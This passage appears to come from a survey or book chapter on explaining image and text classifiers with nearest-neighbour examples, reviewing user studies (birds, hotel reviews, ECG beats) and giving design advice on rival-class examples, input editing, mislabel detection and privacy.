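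Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see an explanation as support for the prediction that comes with it. This is plausible, but the task had no comparison group without explanations, because people who saw neither names nor explanations would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The results therefore can't show how much the prototypes increased people's belief in the predictions. The dog experiment is better evidence for that, since it compared people who saw neighbours with people who didn't.

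In the other task, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the correct one. When the model's prediction was correct, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. They did better with GradCAM heatmaps, at 71.2%.

But with GradCAM, accuracy fell to 26.4% on photographs that the model had misclassified. People could mostly find the model's choice when it was right, but were close to guessing when they needed to correct it. Kim and colleagues didn't run this second version for ProtoPNet, so we don't know whether people would have done better with prototypes.

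Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' warning that a close match for the network may not look like one to a person.

*HIVE* may be unfair to ProtoPNet. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the model's similarity scores and separated the prototypes by class, although the model uses all of them together. Without the scores, a participant can't tell a match that decided the prediction from one that barely affected it. The paper also argues that people are unreliable at rating something as vague as similarity on a fine-grained scale.

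Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because pilot participants had struggled with the technical details. Even with these simpler explanations, the ProtoPNet studies took an average of 13.6 minutes, about twice as long as those for GradCAM. A full explanation of one prediction, with ten prototypes and their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights, would give a fairer picture of the model but would be harder to follow.

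Participants still valued explanations, even though the same studies had found that explanations did little to help them notice mistakes. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for people to choose it over one with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones, such as driving.

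### Examples and highlighted words in deceptive reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, measured people's decisions about text. They used reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half the reviews were genuine ones from TripAdvisor, and half were fakes that people were paid to write. A support vector machine, using which words each review contained, correctly classified 87% of the reviews it had not trained on.

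Eighty people took part in each version of the experiment, and each judged 20 reviews. The examples were the two training reviews most similar to the one being judged, one genuine and one deceptive. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier.

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two examples | 69.7% |
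| Predicted label and word heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and the classifier's accuracy | 74.6% |

People could read the reviews easily, but without help they did no better than guessing. When they weren't shown the predicted label, examples did not significantly improve their accuracy, but highlighted words improved it slightly.

Detecting deceptive hotel reviews is a harder test of examples than classifying photographs of everyday objects. A reader can see that two reviews both praise a clean room near the lake, but can't tell from this whether either writer stayed at the hotel. Similar reviews can help only if the reader knows which similarities are signs of lying. Highlighted words can at least suggest some of these signs. One participant noticed that a deceptive practice review had many highlighted uses of "my", and started looking for "my" and "I" in other reviews.

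Adding examples to the label raised accuracy by almost eight points, which looks like a large benefit. But people can improve in this task just by trusting the classifier more. If someone follows it on a share t of the reviews, whether or not it is right, their expected accuracy is

0.87t + 0.13(1 − t)

because with two classes, disagreeing with a wrong prediction gives the right answer. People with the label and the heatmap followed the classifier 78.7% of the time. Following it at that rate without any judgement about when it was right would have given them 71.2%. They scored 72.5%, so nearly all their advantage came from following the classifier.

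The researchers also tried a heatmap that shaded random words. People who saw it followed the classifier 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the label. The real heatmap had a stronger effect, so its content mattered, but an explanation with no relevant content also increased trust. Examples may have worked in a similar way, but no group saw random examples, so we can't tell how much of their benefit came from their content.

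Lai and Tan point to the same difference between text and images as Jeyakumar and colleagues, but the difference is smaller when people have to perform a task. When the predicted label was shown, word heatmaps beat examples by 2.8 points on reviews. On ImageNet, neighbours beat GradCAM by 3.5 points, a modest lead compared with the near 90% preference for examples in the study of photographs. GradCAM did better on dog breeds.

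### The knowledge that readers bring

Chen, Feng and colleagues offer a theory that fits much of this. They argue that explanations can improve people's understanding of a model, but can't improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors unless they already have relevant intuitions. Shading part of a bird photo shows people what the model used, but they need to know something about birds to judge whether the model should have used it. When the researchers removed the information that people's intuitions depended on, participants became more likely to agree with the model.

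This would explain why lay users benefited from neighbours on ImageNet, where they knew enough about everyday objects to recognise a bad match, but not on dog breeds. It would also explain why examples alone helped so little with hotel reviews, since few people have reliable intuitions about how fake reviews differ from real ones.

The theory may be too pessimistic about labelled examples. It mostly concerns explanations that come from the model, but people assign the labels in many training sets. A reader can learn something about setters from a photograph labelled "Gordon setter", even if the classifier performs badly. The reader still needs some knowledge to judge whether the new dog resembles that one in the relevant ways, but less than they would need to name the breed unaided.

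To learn this from an explanation, people need to see examples from the competing classes. Both experiments that showed neighbouring photographs took them only from the predicted class. A fairer test with dog photographs would show the nearest mountain dogs beside the nearest Gordon setters, each with its label, and measure how often people reject the wrong breed. Lai and Tan showed an example from each class, but they chose a task in which people couldn't tell the classes apart.

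## Explaining an image or text classifier by examples in practice

A designer has to decide whether to show neighbours from competing classes, among other choices. The first choice is who the explanation is for, because tuning a similarity measure is pointless if those readers can't judge the instances.

### Setting up the explanation

A designer can test whether readers are able to judge the instances by showing a few readers pairs of training instances with the labels hidden and asking whether both belong to the same class. If the readers do little better than guessing, showing them neighbours will probably make them more confident but not more accurate, as happened with dog breeds.

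Similarity should be measured on embeddings from the network whose decision needs explaining, usually from a layer near its output, because neighbours from early layers may share only colours or textures. If k-NN on those embeddings is accurate enough, it is better to act on its vote than on the network's prediction.

The neighbours used to explain a classifier should come from its own embedding, even if another network's neighbours look more convincing. In *Explainable Classification of Internet Memes*, Thakur, Ilievski and colleagues built detectors of misogynous memes on embeddings of the text, the picture, and the two combined. For a meme about women and kitchens, all three detectors were right with high confidence. The combined embedding also retrieved memes with the same stereotype, but none of the text embedding's neighbours were about women in the kitchen. Thakur and colleagues, who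 judged the neighbours themselves, take this as a sign that a model can be right for the wrong reasons. Explaining the text detector's answer with the combined embedding's neighbours would hide this evidence.

Five examples are a reasonable number to start with. In their 2022 work on marked patches, Nguyen and colleagues showed up to five photographs per decision. In preliminary tests, they had found other formats too dense for lay users, such as more than ten prototypes or nine matching pairs of patches per image. If more than five neighbours vote, the screen should also show the full vote count, because with k = 20 the top five pictures can be the same whether the vote is 20 to 0 or 12 to 8.

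Direct evidence now supports including examples from rival classes. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 60 lay users to accept or reject a network's labels for photographs of birds. Users were right 54.55% of the time when they saw five examples of the predicted species, and 64.58% of the time when they saw one example from each of the five species the network considered most likely. The number of pictures was the same, so the gain came from the choice of classes. A user who sees only Caspian terns has to decide whether the bird is similar enough to them, while one who also sees an elegant tern can judge which species it resembles more.

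This works only if the right class is among those shown, which is likely when the classifier is good. One of the bird networks ranked the right species in its top ten for 98.63% of photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the rival examples to correct the network. They trained a second network to compare two photographs and return a number near 1 if both seem to show the same class. For each candidate class, they multiply this number by the first network's confidence. Suppose the first network gives "Caspian tern" 0.50 and "elegant tern" 0.30, and comparing the photograph with the nearest example of each returns 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.10 and 0.27, so the answer changes to "elegant tern". This method raised the accuracy of their best bird network from 85.83% to 88.59%, but improved their best dog network by only half a point. The examples affect the answer, although a reader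 still can't see how the second network compares them with the photograph.

In an ordinary k-NN classifier, an example from a rival class may be too far from the input to count toward the prediction. The screen should then label it as a comparison, or readers will think it counted.

Every example needs its label, because the vote counts the labels. Raw distances are less useful. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, considered spacing neighbours by distance on the screen but showed only their order, because users can't interpret a distance between embeddings. But users can't tell from the order alone whether even the first neighbour is far away, as a dog would be from a photograph of a tractor. A designer could give the distance as a comparison, such as "farther from its nearest neighbour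 than 95% of the photographs we tested". DkNN's credibility score uses a similar calibration.

### A husky in the snow

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "husky", and all five neighbours are huskies in snow. As with the cows on grass, the pictures alone can't show whether the animal or the background mattered. Adding more neighbours won't help if those are huskies in snow as well.

We can separate the two readings by changing one thing at a time and running the classifier again:

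| Edited photograph | Expected answer if the dog decides | Expected answer if the snow decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same husky on grass | Husky | Another breed |
| Labrador on the same snow | Labrador | Husky |
| Snow with no dog | No breed scores high | Husky |

If the score for "husky" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when the dog is moved from snow to grass, both the dog and the snow probably contributed to the original score. The editing can also lower the score, for example by leaving a hard edge around the dog. To check for this, we can paste the husky onto a different snowy background. If the score falls there too, at least part of the drop came from the pasting.

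The other method uses real photographs, so it leaves no edges. We search the training set again, leaving out every picture with snow, and look at the nearest neighbours. If the similarity depends mainly on the dog, they should be huskies on grass or indoors. If it depends mainly on the snow, they may be a mixture of breeds on beaches and pale floors. We can also compare distances directly. If a labrador in snow were at a distance of 2.5 and a husky on grass at 4.0, the background would count for more than the breed for this photograph.

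For this search, a person or another classifier would have to label which pictures contain snow. The search may also return no huskies because the training set has none without snow. That result would be useful to know, because training on such a set doesn't require the network to distinguish the dog from its background.

The search shows what the similarity measure responds to. If the original network makes the decision, the edits are the better test because they directly affect its output.

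The same problem arises with text. Suppose a classifier labels "A gripping thriller from start to finish" as positive, and its five neighbours are all positive reviews of thrillers. Either the praise or the genre could explain the label. If the praise matters, changing "gripping" to "tedious" should reverse the label, while changing "thriller" to "romance" should not. We can also compare the distances to the nearest negative review of a thriller and the nearest positive review of a romance. If the negative thriller review is closer, the similarity depends more on genre than on opinion.

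### Neighbours and editing for heartbeats

Suresh and colleagues combined neighbours with editing in an interface for classifying single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A network assigns each beat to one of four classes, one normal and three abnormal. The interface takes the embedding from the network's last hidden layer, a list of 32 numbers, and finds the 50 nearest training beats. The user sees:

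- the beat to be classified
- a bar chart of the 50 neighbours' labels
- a row of 50 dots in order of similarity, coloured by label
- the curves of selected neighbours, drawn on top of one another

At first the interface selects the five nearest neighbours, and the user can drag the selection to others. The curves of the selected beats almost merge into a single line if the beats are alike, and look messy if they differ. Overlaying examples like this suits signals, but photographs would need to be shown side by side.

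The user can also stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the beat, or any section of it. Suresh and colleagues chose these four edits with a cardiologist because they wanted changes a doctor would think of. After each edit, a new row shows the edited beat's neighbours, and lines link those that appear in both rows.

Eleven physicians and three final-year medical students tried the interface by video call and thought aloud as they worked. They also used a version without the editor, and a baseline that showed the network's prediction, its probability and the sections of the curve that LIME rated as important. Each version came with eight right predictions and four wrong ones. These are the average shares that participants agreed with:

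| Predictions | LIME highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown highlights, participants accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. Seven began to name the correct class but changed their minds after seeing the network's answer. When shown neighbours, participants accepted far fewer wrong predictions, though they often asked for more information about the patient instead of rejecting the answer.

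The sample is small, with only 56 judgements for each version (fourteen people judging four wrong predictions), and individuals varied widely. Still, the difference is large, and it is in the opposite direction to the results for lay users shown dogs or birds. These participants knew the subject and could see neighbours from every nearby class.

Participants compared neighbours from competing classes to decide how to label a heartbeat. For one beat, most neighbours were normal and the rest were supraventricular, an abnormal type that starts above the heart's main chambers. One participant noticed that the normal neighbours had a small early bump called a P-wave, while the supraventricular ones and the new beat did not, and correctly labelled the beat supraventricular against the majority.

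Ten of the fourteen participants used the editor to test their guesses. One thought the network had labelled a beat ventricular (another abnormal type) because it was narrow. When the participant stretched the beat, its neighbours shifted towards normal, and the participant became more confident in the label. But another participant said the main spike of a ventricular beat should be broad, which is the usual medical criterion. The two may have meant different parts of the curve. Even so, an edit shows only how the classifier behaves, so the result can seem to confirm a user's mistaken idea.

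Adding the editor also barely changed the agreement rates. Five participants sometimes couldn't explain why the neighbours had changed, and the students in particular often couldn't think of anything to test.

Suresh and colleagues also made smaller demonstrations for drawings and tweets. Erasing the inner rings from a drawing of an onion changed its neighbours to almost all blueberries, so the network had probably classified it as an onion because of the rings. For tweets, they sketched an editor that replaces words with synonyms, antonyms or hashtags.

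### Marking the matching regions

Editing takes effort, and the user has to know what to change. Marking the regions that match can supply a first guess. Kenny, Delaney and Keane, in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, do this for an existing image network:

1. Take the grid of embeddings from the last convolutional layer, one for each region of the input.
2. Use a heatmap method to find the region that counted most towards the prediction.
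3. Retrieve the 50 nearest training photographs.
4. In each one, keep only the regions whose importance is more than a fifth of that photograph's maximum.
5. Among all the regions that remain, find the one whose embedding is closest to the input's region, and draw a box around both.

Step 4 prevents the method from matching the input with a patch that had little to do with the training photograph's class. Kenny and colleagues have a second version, which uses superpixels, for networks without convolutional layers.

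In one of their cases, a network labelled a zebra "fence". The boxes marked blue background and grass in both the zebra photograph and the photographs of fences. As in the husky example, the background probably caused the error, but here the boxes show this to the reader. Without them, the reader would have looked for stripes in the fence photographs.

The boxes mark regions that have similar embeddings and matter to the network, but they are still a hypothesis. Kenny and colleagues describe the region in the training photograph as the place where the network learned the feature. Similarity can't establish that, and an influence estimate would be more relevant. Removing the blue background from the zebra photograph would test whether the background caused the error.

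The boxes should also mark the patches the classifier compared, even when those patches look odd. Boxing the beak because ornithologists look there would make the explanation tidier but less faithful to how the classifier worked. In the 2022 experiments, CHM-Corr classified 83.27% of bird photographs correctly using patches it selected itself, some of them background. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced these with the beak, belly, tail, right wing and right foot, accuracy fell to 81.51%.

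Kenny and colleagues tested their boxes on 163 people, who rated how correct a label was on a scale from 1 to 5. All 24 labels of interest were officially wrong. The boxes did not help people notice clear errors, which in one set of pictures had an average rating of 1.38 without boxes and 1.37 with them. The average for ambiguous pictures in that set rose from 2.83 to 3.04 with boxes. One of these pictures was a pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". The box drew attention to the lemons, so rating that label slightly higher is reasonable. But the researchers separated ambiguous pictures from clear errors only after seeing the ratings, so the effect needs to be replicated.

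### Different examples for different questions

A person who agrees with a prediction and a person who is looking for the cause of an error may need different examples. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, in *AIDE*, sort training examples by their estimated influence and by their label. For a photograph that a network labels "dog" when the only other class is "fish", the four groups are:

| Group | Estimated influence | Label |
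| --- | --- | --- |
| Support | For "dog" | Dog |
| Support by contrast | For "dog" | Fish |
| Oppose | Against "dog" | Fish |
| Oppose by contrast | Against "dog" | Dog |

A training image of a fish can support the prediction "dog" by teaching the network what fish look like, if the input looks different. AIDE sorts training examples into four groups. To explain a correct prediction, it shows the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous input, it shows the "support" and "oppose" groups, which contain the evidence for each class. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups.

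Within each group, AIDE keeps only examples with strong influence. It then picks a few that are highly influential, similar to the input and different from one another. For a spam message about a "secret admirer", selecting by influence alone gave four nearly identical messages. AIDE showed one such message, an advertisement for a dating service and two ordinary messages, one about a date on Sunday.

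In another case, a network labelled a fish "dog". People appeared in all the photographs of dogs that supported this label and the photographs of fish that opposed it, but not in the photographs of fish that supported it by contrast. Nematov and colleagues concluded that the network associated people with dogs, and they found other misclassified fish photographed with people. The contrasting fish make the people stand out, though a plain list of neighbours might also have shown the people.

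AIDE's weakness is that a user has to say whether the prediction is right before it can choose the examples. Developers with labelled test data can do this, but a doctor with a new patient can't. A doctor who wrongly believes the prediction would see only examples that support it. Unless the user knows the correct label, it seems safer to treat every prediction as ambiguous and show examples for and against it.

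Thirty-three volunteers rated AIDE, and all agreed that the contrast between groups helped them. They saw no other method and made no decisions that the researchers could score, so their ratings are evidence that people like the format. AIDE has also been tried only with two classes.

### Errors and gaps in the training data

A mislabelled instance often has a different label from most of its neighbours. To search a whole training set, a developer can find the neighbours of every instance, excluding the instance itself, and list the instances whose labels differ from the majority of their neighbours. People then check the list. It is best to use embeddings from a network that wasn't trained on the instance, because training on a cat mislabelled as a dog can move its embedding closer to those of dogs.

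A label that disagrees with its neighbours may still be correct. Physicians using the ECG interface asked why some abnormal-looking beats were labelled "normal". The original annotators had also seen the beats before and after each one, so they may well have been right. The question was still useful because it revealed that the classifier lacked information the annotators had used.

Nematov and colleagues measured how well examples reveal odd labels by planting some. They added 110 French messages to a set of English text messages, labelling 88 as spam and 22 as "ham", meaning not spam. They then explained the network's predictions for French test messages and counted how many of the opposing examples were French messages labelled ham. They also tried two other rules, changing the labels of existing messages so that most, but not all, followed the rule. The table gives the share of opposing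 examples that broke the rule:

| Planted rule | AIDE | Influence functions | Relative influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French messages are spam | 90% | 91% | 25% |
| Short messages with a question mark are spam | 80% | 74% | 10% |
| Messages with four digits in a row are ham | 87% | 86% | 15% |

Ordinary influence functions did almost as well as AIDE here. Relative influence did badly because it gives less weight to training examples that affect many predictions, as mislabelled examples often do. Reducing the weight of such wide-reaching examples had made explanations look more sensible in the tests by Hanawa and colleagues, so a developer looking for bad labels may want a measure that would give users strange examples.

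The figures show how much of what AIDE displayed was relevant, but not how many of the 22 odd French messages it found. Nematov and colleagues also didn't compare it with plain nearest neighbours, which might have done well with the first rule because French messages resemble each other more than they resemble English ones.

Missing data is harder to recognise. In the ECG data, 89.3% of beats were normal, and the network classified 99.6% of these correctly. Only 2.7% were supraventricular, and it classified 70.5% of those correctly. Rare beats often had neighbours that looked wrong, because the training set held too few good matches. None of the participants thought of this explanation until the researchers told them about it afterwards. Printing the number of training instances beside each class name would be a simple remedy.

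### Storage, privacy and deletion

Embeddings usually take up a manageable amount of storage. Those of the 81,123 training beats, with 32 four-byte numbers each, take up about 10 megabytes. Those of a million photographs, with 2,048 such numbers each, take up about 8 gigabytes, plus the space for the photographs themselves. Approximate search can avoid comparing the input with every stored embedding.

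The additions can take more computation than the search. Kenny and colleagues' grid method took about 2 seconds per explanation with ten neighbours on an ordinary processor, and their superpixel method took about 60. AIDE has to estimate the influence of every training instance on each prediction, and the computation this takes grows with the size of the training set multiplied by the number of parameters.

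Displaying training data can expose the people in it. One message that AIDE showed as an opposing example accuses someone of taking the sender's phone number from an employer's paperwork. That dataset is public, but a company that trained a classifier on its customers' messages would show one customer's words to another. Removing names may not be enough, because a photograph or an unusual story can still identify a person.

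Removing a photograph from the vote is easier than removing its effect on the network. If someone asks a company to erase a photograph, the company can delete the picture, its label and its embedding, and the next-nearest photograph takes its place in future votes. If the company deletes only the picture, the vote stays the same, but nobody can inspect that neighbour. The photograph also influenced the network's parameters during training. Removing that effect completely requires retraining the network without the photograph and then recalculating every stored embedding. Deletion can also conflict with the right to contest a decision, since a person who appeals later may need to see the erased neighbour.

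If the training data must stay private, the designer can use a different set of examples for the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the stored images in their classifiers can be adjusted or swapped for an outside collection. A hospital could keep a network trained on private scans and search only scans from patients who agreed to have them shown. It would have to measure the accuracy of the vote again, because the vote would be based on different scans.

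A smaller step is to cover part of an example, as Thakur and colleagues did by putting white boxes over explicit or offensive content in the memes they published. The covered part may be what made the meme a neighbour, so the screen should at least include a description of it.

### When to use attributes instead

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable when the attributes are readable. In a one-sentence review, a highlighted "tedious" takes less time to read than five other reviews and doesn't expose other writers' words. Highlighting also resolves the question left open in the thriller example, because "tedious" and "thriller" get separate scores.

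The same is true of a small table. If a patient's record has three columns, three scores show the doctor directly what raised the predicted risk, whereas five similar patients would give fifteen values to compare. Attributes are also more useful to someone who wants to change the outcome. For example, a loan applicant can act on "debt too high" but not on resembling five people who defaulted. Neighbours become useful again if the applicant suspects that the lender's past decisions were wrong, because those decisions are the labels.

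The ECG baseline shows a limit of this advice. It highlighted sections of a curve, and one participant couldn't tell whether a section mattered for its height or its width. Before choosing highlights, a designer should check that readers can tell which property of a highlighted part mattered.
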